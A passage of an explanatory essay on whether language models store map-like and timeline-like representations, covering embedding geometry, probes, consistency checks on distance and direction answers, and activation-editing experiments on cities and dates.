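Distances in the full space are easier to interpret with a theory of what shape to expect. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives one from how often words occur near each other. It starts with a measure of similarity between two words. Let P₁₂ be how often both occur in the same short stretch of text, and let P₁ and P₂ be how often each occurs overall. Then

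similarity = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / ½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂)

The similarity of two words is 0 if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they do so three times as often. Algorithms such as Word2Vec give each word a static vector, so that multiplying two words' vectors entry by entry and adding up the results approximately gives their similarity.

The theory's main assumption is that the similarity of two months, years or places depends only on how far apart they are. January should be as similar to March as June is to August. In English Wikipedia, this is approximately true for months and years.

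The four seasons are enough to show why this produces a circle. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0.2 with the opposite season. Now give spring, summer, autumn and winter the numbers 1, 0, −1 and 0. For each season, multiply these numbers by its similarities and add up the results:

spring: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8
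summer: 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 0

Autumn gives −0.8 and winter 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.8. A pattern that keeps its shape in this way is called an eigenvector, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. Apart from a pattern that is the same for every season, which drops out when one subtracts the average, there are three:

| Season | First pattern | Second pattern | Third pattern |
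|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Autumn | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Winter | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The principal components of the word vectors follow these patterns, and those with larger eigenvalues account for more of the variation. Plotting the first pattern against the second puts the seasons in order around a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The first two patterns are waves that rise and fall once a year, and the third is a faster wave with a smaller eigenvalue.

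With twelve months, the patterns are smoother waves, and the first two again form a circle. The third component goes up and down twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle. This shape appeared in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. May was out of place in the word vectors because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, it moved towards its proper place over successive layers when the prompt made clear that the word meant the month.

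### A curve for years and a sheet for states

Years don't repeat, so their curve has two ends. The slowest wave runs from low at one end to high at the other. The next slowest is high in the middle and low at both ends, and plotting the two together gives a horseshoe. Faster waves add ripples in additional dimensions. The word vectors for 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves closely, except for kinks around the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at great length.

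Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found the same shape without a language model, in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured how often two members disagreed and used an exponential formula that makes large disagreements count for less. Each party's members then formed a horseshoe, roughly in order of ideology. Diaconis and colleagues show that if members were evenly spaced from left to right, multidimensional scaling on their exact distances would put them on a straight line. The line bends because the formula levels off, giving almost the same value to pairs that are far apart and pairs that are very far apart.

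For places, the symmetry theory predicts a curved sheet. The test on the 48 contiguous US states used a model in which similarity falls exponentially with distance. The predicted components change slowly across the country, for instance from east to west. The components of Wikipedia word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B looked similar when plotted on a map. The researchers compared them by eye and left out Gemma's first component because it reflected whether a state's name had two tokens, as "New York" does.

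Gemma's activations for years also depended on spelling. The model splits years into digits, and 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations because they end in the same two digits. A full-space comparison could therefore make 1835 seem too close to 1935. A distance test on years should include such pairs to show how much of the pattern comes from spelling.

### How a linear probe straightens the curve

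A linear probe can recover dates from a rippled curve because a straight line is itself a sum of waves. If dates run evenly from −1 to 1, then

date = (2/π) × (sin πt − ½ sin 2πt + ⅓ sin 3πt − …)

where t is the date on that scale. Each component contains one wave, so the probe only needs to give each wave the right weight. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* works out the remaining error when a probe has only the slowest waves. In the simplest case, the nth sine wave accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variation in dates, which gives the following scores:

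| Number of sine waves | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.94 |

In this case, each sine wave comes with a cosine wave that doesn't help the probe, so ten sine waves take up about twenty components. With many components, doubling their number roughly halves the share of the variation in dates that the probe leaves unexplained. For places, halving that share takes about four times as many components, because the waves have to cover two dimensions. This would help explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's R² rose slowly as they added components.

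The researchers tested the prediction on Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted the probe to 60 years and tested it on 60 others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. The test error rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, the number of training years, but a ridge penalty removed this peak.

The curve could be an advantage. On a straight timeline, a weighted sum of the coordinates can only rise or fall steadily with the date, but on a curve with many waves, some weights can produce a sum that peaks near 1945 and is low before and after. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest that models bend their representations so that linear steps can calculate more from them. Interventions are needed to test whether models compute with these shapes.

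### Removing every pair of months

The months formed a circle even when the vectors were built without information from sentences that mention two months together. The researchers replaced the similarity of every pair of months with 0, as if months occurred near each other only by chance. They then built new vectors with 1,000 dimensions from the similarities of 25,000 words. They left May out when finding the components, and the other months still formed a circle in the right order. The similarities between the months' vectors were also close to the values the researchers had removed.

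This works because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. "July" and "August" are therefore similar in their relations to thousands of other words, even if no sentence mentions both. The researchers set only 144 of the 625 million similarities to zero. Vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce those zeros exactly, but these vectors have only 1,000 dimensions, so they have to capture broad patterns, such as the seasons.

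Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in the right order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, because their use doesn't vary with the season.

This is the study's best evidence against a simple form of the pairwise hypothesis. The vectors contained relations between months that did not appear explicitly in the altered data, because each month had a position relative to the rest of the vocabulary. But static word vectors do not answer questions, so although the experiment supports the idea that positions are stored, it does not show that anything uses the relations among them.

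### Dates in order but not in line

The theory also predicts how distances behave in the full space. For years, similarity falls roughly exponentially with the gap between them. If each year has a similarity of 1 with itself and exp(−t/s) with a year t years away, the squared distance between their vectors is

1 + 1 − 2 exp(−t/s) = 2(1 − exp(−t/s))

The constant s controls how quickly similarity falls. With s = 50 years, chosen for illustration, the distances are

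| Gap in years | Distance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 1.32 |
| 200 | 1.40 |
| 500 | 1.41 |

A 200-year gap is twenty times as long as a 10-year gap, but the distance between the vectors is only 2.3 times as large. No two vectors can be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart. Beyond about two centuries, the distances are so nearly equal that a small amount of noise would hide the differences.

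The middle date is therefore not between the others in the ordinary geometrical sense. Going from 1800 to 2000 through 1900 covers 1.32 + 1.32 = 2.63, before rounding, compared with 1.40 directly. The betweenness score for 1900 is

(1.963 − 1.729 − 1.729) / (2 × 1.729) = −0.43

where 1.963 and 1.729 are the squared distances for 200 and 100 years. This is barely above the −0.5 of three points with no arrangement at all. Dates closer together do only slightly better. For 1890, 1900 and 1910 the score is −0.09, and in this model it never reaches 0, however small the gaps.

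The order can still be recovered, because the two outer dates are always the farthest apart. Here 1800 and 2000 are 1.40 apart and the other two pairs are each 1.32 apart, so 1900 must be in the middle. A full-space test should check which pair is farthest apart, instead of requiring the two shorter distances to add up to the longest. The stricter test would reject a timeline that a linear probe could read almost perfectly.

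### Distance along the curve

To estimate distance along a curve or sheet, researchers link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure the shortest route through the links. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2021), in *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance*, show why this can recover real distances when straight lines through the full space distort them. They applied the method to a table showing which pairs of airports, among about 10,000, had flights between them. The layout of the United States was warped before this step, but afterwards New York and Los Angeles were at opposite ends of the country.

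A good map of Europe can be recovered from a list of flights, even though the list doesn't use a map. Recovering one from a model's activations in the same way would therefore not be evidence that the model compares the positions of places.

Modell and colleagues applied the method to the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into simpler parts, to isolate the parts related to years. They ranked the years by their distance along the curve from 1900. This ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.97 with the true order, which means almost every pair of years was in the right order.

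But the spacing was uneven, with recent years farther apart. Distances along the curve matched differences in log(2019 − year) much better, with a correlation of 0.99. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so on this scale a year's position depends on how long before the model's release it was. The distance from 1900 to 1910 is log(119/109) = 0.09, while the distance from 1989 to 1999 is log(30/20) = 0.41, more than four times as large.

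This conflicts with the assumption that similarity depends only on the gap between two years, which would give every decade the same length. The studies used different models and periods, so both could be correct for their own data. Modell and colleagues also tried the logarithmic scale only after the ordinary one had failed. A good check would be whether the best-fitting constant changes with the release date when the measurement is repeated on models from other years.

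Calendar dates fitted a simpler pattern, a single curve. In an OpenAI text-embedding model, distances around this curve correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counting 31 December and 1 January as neighbours. Straight-line similarity matched the gap between nearby dates but was unreliable for dates far apart.

With this method, a single false link between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that can ruin many of the distances. Modell and colleagues say researchers often have to remove such links by hand, which means they could choose the links that give the map they expect. Modell and colleagues also usually had to keep only a few principal components of the text embeddings before the distances matched any simple scale. They suspect the discarded components contain real information about other aspects of meaning.

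The exponential formula suggests another reason to keep only a few components. With s = 50, a step of one year has a length of 0.20, so a century adds up to 19.9 in one-year steps but only 6.0 in ten-year steps. The measured length therefore depends on how closely spaced the examples are, which is a serious problem for a list with many deaths in the twentieth century and few in the tenth. The guarantees in both papers require similarity to level off smoothly as the gap shrinks to zero, and the exponential formula doesn't do this. Dropping the fastest waves smooths the curve and makes its length less dependent on the spacing.

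None of these studies measures whether one city lies between two others in the activations. A useful test would take sets of three places in the same country, so that country labels couldn't help, and compare betweenness scores from a model's activations with those from static word vectors. The uneven spacing of years in GPT-2 already gives a testable prediction. On the logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 1900 and 1999 is about 1970, so if GPT-2 relies on distance along this curve, its answers should place the middle of the century about twenty years too late.

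## Checking whether a model's answers fit a single map or timeline

A researcher can also test for a map without looking inside the model, by asking it about the distances, directions or order among many places or events. If the model uses one set of positions, all its answers should fit a single map or timeline, even those that are factually wrong. The questions should include pairs that texts seldom mention together, such as Lille and Gdańsk.

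### Triangles and stress

Suppose a model gives the following distances between three cities.

| Pair | Model's answer | Closest possible layout |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon–Madrid | 500 km | 600 km |
| Madrid–Rome | 1,400 km | 1,500 km |
| Lisbon–Rome | 2,200 km | 2,100 km |

The route through Madrid is only 1,900 km long, so these answers break the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. The closest possible layout puts the cities in a line and spreads the 300 km discrepancy equally over the three distances.

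Multidimensional scaling finds the closest layout for any number of places, and its stress measures how badly that layout fits. *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (2024), which uses the method to map dialects, gives this formula:

stress = √(sum of (answer − distance in the layout)² / sum of answer²)

For the three cities, the stress is √(30,000/7,050,000), or about 0.065. A perfect fit has a stress of 0. For places far apart, the layout should be on a globe, with distances measured along its surface.

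Stress can reveal contradictions that the triangle inequality misses. If a model's answers put four cities all 1,000 km from one another, any three of them can form a triangle, but all four can't be arranged that way on Earth. The best flat layout is a square, with a stress of 0.17.

The test becomes much stricter as the number of cities grows. There are n(n − 1)/2 distances between n cities, but 2n − 3 numbers are enough to fix their layout. Each city has a latitude and a longitude, which gives 2n numbers, and three of these are unnecessary because rotating the whole layout on the globe changes no distance. For 93 cities, 183 numbers have to account for 4,278 distances.

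No fixed stress value distinguishes a map from a collection of separate facts, so a researcher can get a baseline by shuffling the model's answers among the pairs and recalculating the stress. The researcher should also ask for straight-line distances, because even correct road distances don't fit a globe.

### Mistakes that agree with each other

Correct answers always fit the globe, so the useful evidence is in the model's mistakes. For example, if a model's map places Warsaw 200 km too far east, the distances it gives from Warsaw to Berlin and Paris should both be about 200 km too long, and the distance to Minsk should be about 170 km too short.

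To check this, a researcher can fit a layout to most of the answers and use it to predict the rest. If the layout predicts them better than the true map does, the model's mistakes share a pattern that the pairwise hypothesis doesn't explain. But this result wouldn't distinguish the map hypothesis from the attribute hypothesis if the model could write out its calculations. If the errors depend mainly on which countries the two places are in, the model may be relying on group labels.

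Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, came close to running this test. They had LLaMA-13B complete sentences such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is" for 93 US cities. They treated each city in turn as unknown, arranged all the cities by multidimensional scaling, and fitted the layout to the known positions of the other cities. The table shows how far the unknown city landed from its true position when the layout included cities from the whole country or only those in one census division.

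| Source of the distances | Mean error, whole country | Mean error, one division |
|---|---|---|
| True distances | 190 km | 57 km |
| LLaMA-13B's answers | 347 km | 177 km |
| How often the names occur together in text | 1,237 km | 426 km |
| Random | 1,440 km | 483 km |

Even with the true distances, the method gives an error of 190 km, probably because it fits a flat layout to degrees of latitude and longitude. The scaling also started from the true coordinates of the known cities, which may have helped it find a realistic layout. But it started from the same coordinates when it used counts of names occurring together, and the result was little better than chance, so LLaMA-13B's answers must contain much more geographical information than those counts.

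It is less clear how the model produced its answers. The answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the true distances, so they would give a fairly good map even if the model had memorised them one by one. Bhandari and colleagues don't report the stress or test whether the mistakes are consistent with each other.

### Errors that follow borders

Stevens and Coupe, in *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (1978), discovered the common mistake about Reno by asking people in San Diego to draw a line on a circle showing its direction. Most drew the line pointing northeast, but Reno is to the northwest. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people store the relation between two places only if both are in the same larger unit, such as a state. For places in different states, people infer it from the positions of the states.

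A consistency test can expose this kind of error. Reno is about 180 km from Sacramento, California. At Reno's latitude, San Diego's line of longitude is about 370 km east of Sacramento's, so Reno is too close to Sacramento to be east of San Diego. If someone gives both distances correctly but puts Reno east of San Diego, no map can fit all three answers.

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, looked for the same distortion in three models. They asked 14 questions about the direction from one city to another, ten times each. For seven of the questions, inferring the direction from the positions of the cities' states, countries or continents would give a wrong answer.

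| Model | Correct, misleading questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 86% |
| Llama-2 70B | 7% | 89% |

The gap is large, but most of the wrong answers did not repeat the human error. The questions asked for an intercardinal direction, such as northeast or southeast. On six of the seven misleading questions, most wrong answers gave the nearest of north, south, east and west instead. For example, the models almost always said that Toronto is east of Portland, Oregon, whereas a model misled by the border would have said "northeast". The expected answer was southeast, but "east" is the better description because Toronto is only 4 degrees south of due east from Portland on a flat map.

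Even "northeast" is defensible, because although Toronto is farther south than Portland, the shortest route there starts slightly north of east. Asking which city is farther north would avoid both problems.

GPT-4 gave correct coordinates for Portland and Toronto but said Toronto was east of Portland, which wasn't the expected direction. Fulman and colleagues conclude that the models recall coordinates without using them to work out directions. This example would be good evidence for the attribute hypothesis if GPT-4 had answered "north", which contradicts the coordinates, but "east" is consistent with them.

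Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, gave GPT-4.1 a 22-question version of the test. It correctly answered seven of the ten questions with misleading borders, and all ten when the prompt included the cities' coordinates. They report that, without coordinates, models assumed Toronto was north of Portland because Canada is north of the United States, the same error people make. GPT-4.1 probably knows the latitudes of such large cities, and if so, it doesn't always use them to compare cities. But the evidence is a difference of only three questions.

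In the larger direction tests in *GPSBench*, fourteen models chose the right compass direction between two named cities 52 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the questions gave coordinates instead of names, GPT-5.1 was right 71 per cent of the time, even though it calculated exact bearings almost perfectly in another task. This is probably because some questions are ambiguous. In one example, the second place is 40 degrees north and 43 degrees west of the first, and the accepted answer is "west", but the shortest route between them starts out closer to north.

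In another task, models judge whether a city lies roughly on the direct path between two others. The average score was 86 per cent. Even Qwen3-8B scored 80 per cent, though it chose the right direction between named cities only 35 per cent of the time. Some of the questions may be too easy. For example, knowing each place's continent is enough to tell whether Canberra is on the way from Gröbenzell, in Germany, to Dois Irmãos, in Brazil.

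### Maps of land and water

The blog post *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* (2025) gave dozens of models one pair of coordinates at a time and asked them to say in one word whether the location was land or water. It then plotted the probability of "land" for points across the globe, mostly 2 degrees apart.

The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, answered "land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, smooth blobs appeared roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and larger models produced recognisable continents. The author argues that memorising particular locations would not be expected to produce smooth shapes. This is reasonable, but a network that takes in two numbers may produce smooth shapes without representing distances between places. One Qwen map also had a cross where the latitude and longitude were the same number, so the typed digits influenced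 the answers.

These maps don't test consistency. Any pattern of land and water is a possible map, so the answers can't contradict each other the way distances can. The maps also start from coordinates, whereas the dispute is about what a model does with place names. As a better test, a reader of the post suggested asking the same model to draw a map and checking whether the drawing has the same errors. Shared errors would suggest that both come from a single store of information.

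### Putting events in order

Consistency checks are stricter for dates than for places. Magna Carta dates from 1215, the Black Death reached England in 1348, and Constantinople fell in 1453, so the gaps are 133, 105 and 238 years. On a timeline, the longest of three gaps must equal the sum of the other two. Answers of 130, 100 and 200 years therefore couldn't all be true, although distances of 130, 100 and 200 miles could fit on a flat map because they satisfy the triangle inequality.

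Answers to questions about order alone can form a cycle, in which A comes before B, B before C, and C before A. A model that answered at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three. A rate of 10 per cent would therefore still be 40 per cent of the rate expected from guessing.

A researcher can also compare a model's answers about the order of events with the dates it gives for each event separately. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, ran a similar test on ten other quantities, including river lengths and building heights. They asked models for each number separately and also asked which of two items had the larger value. Comparing the separate numbers gave the right answer substantially more often than asking the models to compare the items directly.

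The direct comparisons depended partly on which item the question named first, how famous each item was, and which words tended to appear near its name. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their numbers, especially when they were accurate.

The small models behaved much as the attribute hypothesis predicts. They could state a value for each item but often compared two items without using those values. Models might treat dates and locations differently, but any test of event order should include each question with the events in both orders. Otherwise, a preference for the event named first could look like a mistake about time.

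### Good directions from an impossible street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that a network can navigate well even when its answers don't fit any possible map. They trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "east". For two of the models, the starting points and destinations came from taxi records.

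One model was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. All three produced valid routes between new pairs of intersections at least 96 per cent of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection from their activations in more than 90 per cent of cases.

The researchers then checked whether the models treated each place consistently. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same moves should be possible from there. The consistency score in the table is 1 if a model always allows the same continuations after any two such routes. The last three columns show how often a model still completed a valid route when the researchers replaced some of its moves with random legal ones.

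| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Consistency score | No detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that each model's routes implied. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors can't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

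A general-purpose language model could therefore also have an incoherent map even when a probe succeeds and its answers are good. But these networks learned only from sequences of moves, and a street map concerns connections between intersections rather than distances. The model trained on random walks also handled detours very well despite its incoherent map, so incoherence doesn't always make a model fragile.

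Researchers could adapt the consistency check to language models by describing the same place in two ways. A model should give the same distance from Berlin to "Warsaw" as from Berlin to "the capital of Poland".

### When the model writes out its working

Consistent answers are weaker evidence for a map if the model could have calculated them in writing, which recent models do very well. When *GPSBench* supplied the coordinates, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 99.9 per cent of distances right, and GPT-4.1 got 99.1 per cent. A right answer was one within 5 km or 5 per cent of the true distance, whichever was larger. The prompt allowed models to show their reasoning or calculations, and some of GPT-4.1's answers included formulas, although Truong and colleagues say they didn't use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. The scores therefore don't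 show how well these models can answer immediately.

Reasoning in writing can also change which information a model uses. When Lehmann and colleagues let models do this, models of every size relied more on their own numbers. A model's immediate answers could therefore contradict its stored coordinates, while its answers after written reasoning agree with them. Asking every question with and without written reasoning would show how much of the consistency comes from the writing.

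To get answers without reasoning first, a researcher can ask for only a number, limit the length of the reply and discard replies that show working. This isn't enough for models that produce hidden reasoning before the visible reply. One reader of *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* found no way to turn off GPT-5's reasoning through OpenAI's API. Openly available models are safer because a researcher can run them directly and read the probabilities of the first token after the question.

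Researchers can also choose places whose coordinates the model gets slightly wrong. *GPSBench* has many candidates. When Truong and colleagues gave models a city's name and one of its coordinates, the models supplied the other to within 0.1 degrees only 8 per cent of the time on average. If a model puts a town too far east when asked for its coordinates, the researcher can check whether its immediate answers about distance contain the same error. A match across many towns would suggest that both kinds of answer use the same stored positions, though the researcher would have to intervene on the activations to confirm it.

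## Changing stored positions and watching the answers

When Gurnee and Tegmark's study appeared in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that something in a model can correlate with location without representing it. Texts mention Dallas with Austin and Chicago with Milwaukee, and much simpler methods had already recovered rough geography from such patterns. He also noticed that the published map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic, which no sensible person would do.

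Marcus quoted a test that the computer scientist Ernie Davis suggested to him. The test is to ask the model for the distance between a city that the map wrongly places in the Atlantic and a city that it places correctly. If the answer doesn't match the misplaced position, the model probably isn't using the positions that the probe recovered. Davis was willing to bet "very long odds" that it wouldn't match.

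Davis's test looks for the right thing, but a misplaced dot may be the probe's mistake and not the model's. A probe fitted by least squares pulls its predictions towards the average place. On average, it puts a place at roughly R² times its true distance from the mean. Suppose the average longitude on the list is 10 degrees east. New York, at 74 degrees west, is 84 degrees from the average. With an R² of 0.91, a typical prediction for a place at that longitude would be about 76 degrees from the average, or 66 degrees west. That is more than 600 km out to sea, even if the model's own position for New York is right. (This can't explain errors of thousands of miles.)

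An intervention avoids the problem because the researcher moves the stored position and can compare the model's answers before and after. If an answer changes in the expected way, the model uses that position when it answers, which a correlation alone would not show. This meets part of Marcus's objection. He also wanted a model that supports reliable inferences about new questions, so it matters which answers change.

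### Editing one date or place at a time

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that work like their probes. A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward step. It takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adds a fixed pattern back to the activation in proportion to the result. In Llama-2-7B, they found a neuron in layer 19 whose value had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a famous title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. Holding the neuron at a series of fixed values was enough to change the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book.

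They held the neuron fixed on every token of the prompt, including the "19" just before the answer. The neuron might therefore affect the digit the model is about to write rather than the date it has retrieved for the song. Comparing it with nine other neurons from the same layer can't separate these two possibilities.

They also set individual neurons to zero and searched Wikipedia articles for the passages where this most increased the model's prediction loss. For one space neuron, the ten most affected passages were all about climate. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which would cut the probability of the correct token to about an eighth, if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard. For another space neuron, the model had to predict the name of a region of Europe in most of the passages, such as one describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The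 passages for two time neurons were mostly about songs and albums.

Climate depends on latitude, so a stored latitude would help the model predict it, but so would a label for the tropics. The other space neuron looks even more like a label. The lists are also hard to interpret because they contain only the worst cases, from articles the researchers chose for being about places and entertainment.

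In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited whole activations instead of single neurons. They used partial least squares to find a few directions in the activations that vary together with the value the model gives when asked, whether or not that value is correct. In Llama-2-13B, seven directions predicted people's birth years with an R² of 0.91.

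They then shifted the activations along one direction at a time and asked the model for the value again. The table gives some of its answers about the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, for the direction that gave the most orderly results.

| Strength of the edit | Birth year the model gives |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1968 |
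| 1.0 | 2012 |

The answers were in the right order but unevenly spaced. An upward edit of 0.4 added 55 years, while a downward edit of 0.5 subtracted only 20. The answers were even less orderly along the direction that best predicted birth years, where moderate downward edits gave 1619 but the strongest gave 1815. A researcher can therefore make the model give an earlier or later year, but can't reliably choose which year.

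The rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the model's answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.55 for longitude, measured over 100 people or places that the researchers hadn't used to find the directions. The jump in longitude at the date line may explain part of the difference.

The edits also had large side effects. Pushing an activation towards a later birth year tended to give a later year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. This could be reasonable, since people can't die before they are born. But in Llama-2-7B, edits affected unrelated properties almost as consistently as their targets, with an average correlation of 0.53 for unrelated properties and 0.65 for targets. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some of the directions may encode small and large numbers in general, which the model turns into a year or a population depending on the question. The results for elevation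 also fit this explanation. The directions predicted elevation poorly in Llama-2-13B, with an R² of 0.43, yet edits along them changed the answers very consistently, with a correlation of 0.88.

### A country label can produce the same result

Chen and colleagues edited the model's activations for cities. They calculated how a small change in each entry would affect their position probe's error, changed every entry in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated this many times. For a linear probe with squared errors, each step adds or subtracts a multiple of the probe's weights.

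Chen and colleagues first trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the last layer of GPT-Neo. Edits to an earlier layer that moved cities closer to their true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, edits that moved them further away made it less accurate, and random edits made no difference. When they moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer. They take this as evidence that GPT-Neo has learned an internal model of space and hasn't just memorised its training data.

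But a model with no coordinates would behave the same way. Suppose its activations contain one entry for each of four countries, which is 1 if the city is in that country and 0 if not. A longitude probe would use each country's longitude as the weight for its entry. To move Tokyo west, the edit would subtract 0.002 times each weight from the matching entry.

| Entry | Probe's weight | Tokyo before | Tokyo after |
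|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 140 | 1 | 0.72 |
| China | 105 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Brazil | −50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Argentina | −60 | 0 | 0.12 |

The probe's estimate for Tokyo falls from 140 to about 67 degrees east. The entries for Asian countries go down, those for South American countries go up, and Japan's is still the highest. Chen and colleagues found this pattern, which comes from labels alone.

Their other experiment tested the model's own predictions. They gave GPT-Neo a prompt stating that a city "is located in the country of", edited the representation of the last token of the city's name midway through the model, and checked whether the next word was the correct country. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points after 80 steps towards the city's true coordinates, but fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from them.

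The fall is less impressive than it seems, because repeated steps away from a target can push an activation far outside its normal range. With a linear probe and squared error, each step multiplies the error by a constant. If that constant is 0.9 for steps towards the target and 1.1 for steps away, 80 steps towards it shrink an error of 5 degrees to about 0.001 degrees, while 80 steps away increase it to about 10,000 degrees. An activation so far outside its normal range could ruin almost any prediction. Comparing the result with a random edit of the same size would show how much of the fall is related to location.

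Even without these problems, the experiments would all fit the attribute hypothesis, because each one changes the stored information about one song, person or city and then tests the model's answer to a question about that same item. A model that looked up gazetteer entries and never compared them would respond in the same way.

### Moving Paris and asking about Berlin

A test of the map hypothesis has to move one place and ask about its relations to others. Suppose a researcher wants to move Paris 10 degrees east without changing its latitude. If W holds the probe's weights, with one row for longitude and one for latitude, the researcher needs a change d in the activation for which Wd = (10, 0). The smallest such change is

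d = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(10, 0)

Adding a multiple of the longitude weights can change the latitude as well as the longitude. In the three-number example used earlier to explain linear probes, the activation for Paris was (2, −1, 3), the longitude weights were (1, 5, 2) and the latitude weights were (10, 4, 8). Adding a third of the longitude weights raises the longitude by 10 degrees and the latitude by 15, which would put Paris in central Norway. The formula instead gives a change of (−0.85, 2.18, −0.02), which makes the activation (1.15, 1.18, 2.98). The probe then gives 12 degrees east and still gives 49 degrees north.

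Moving Paris 10 degrees east would put it in Bavaria, near Regensburg. The table shows how the model's answers should change if it calculates them from stored positions. Directions are in degrees clockwise from north.

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Paris to Berlin | 877 km | 414 km | −463 km |
| Distance from Paris to Madrid | 1,053 km | 1,574 km | +521 km |
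| Distance from Berlin to Madrid | 1,869 km | 1,869 km | None |
| Direction from Paris to Berlin | 58° | 10° | −48° |
| Direction from Paris to Madrid | 209° | 239° | +30° |

Under the attribute and pairwise hypotheses, none of these answers should change.

The pattern is more informative than any single answer. An edit that made the model favour larger numbers would lengthen both of the distances from Paris, whereas moving Paris east should shorten one and lengthen the other. A simple score compares the changes the researcher observes with the ones the map hypothesis predicts:

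score = sum of (predicted change × observed change) / sum of (predicted change²)

If the three distances change by −300, +340 and 0 km, the score is 0.65, so the edit had about two thirds of its expected effect, in the right pattern. If the distances from Paris both grow by 200 km, the score is only 0.02. A real test would use dozens of reference cities in all directions and measure changes from the model's answers before the edit, since those may already be wrong.

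One control is to make random edits of the same size. Their average score should be close to zero. If they disrupt the answers as much as the real edit, the real edit is probably too large. The researcher should also check that the model still describes Paris as the capital of France and gives the same population.

Country labels need a separate control, because a model that took Paris to be a German city would also put it closer to Berlin and farther from Madrid. One way to control for this is to move Paris only four degrees east, which keeps it in France, near Nancy. The country label then gives no reason for any answer to change, but on a map the distance to Berlin should fall to 642 km and the distance to Madrid should rise to 1,228 km.

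The researcher can also change the label directly, by subtracting the average activation for French places and adding the average for German ones. If the activations also contain coordinates, this shifts them by the difference between the two averages. Suppose French places average 46.5 degrees north and 2.5 east, and German places 51 north and 10.5 east. The swap should move Paris 4.5 degrees north and 8 degrees east, close to Hamburg and about 225 km from Berlin. A model that uses positions should therefore give clearly different distances after the two edits, which we wouldn't expect from a model that uses only labels.

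A failed edit would be weak evidence against a map. The directions given by the probe's weights are good for reading positions, but the model's layers may use slightly different ones. The edit may also come too late, after attention has copied the position of Paris to other tokens. Later layers may also restore the original value, which Heinzerling and Inui tried to counteract by editing five neighbouring layers at once.
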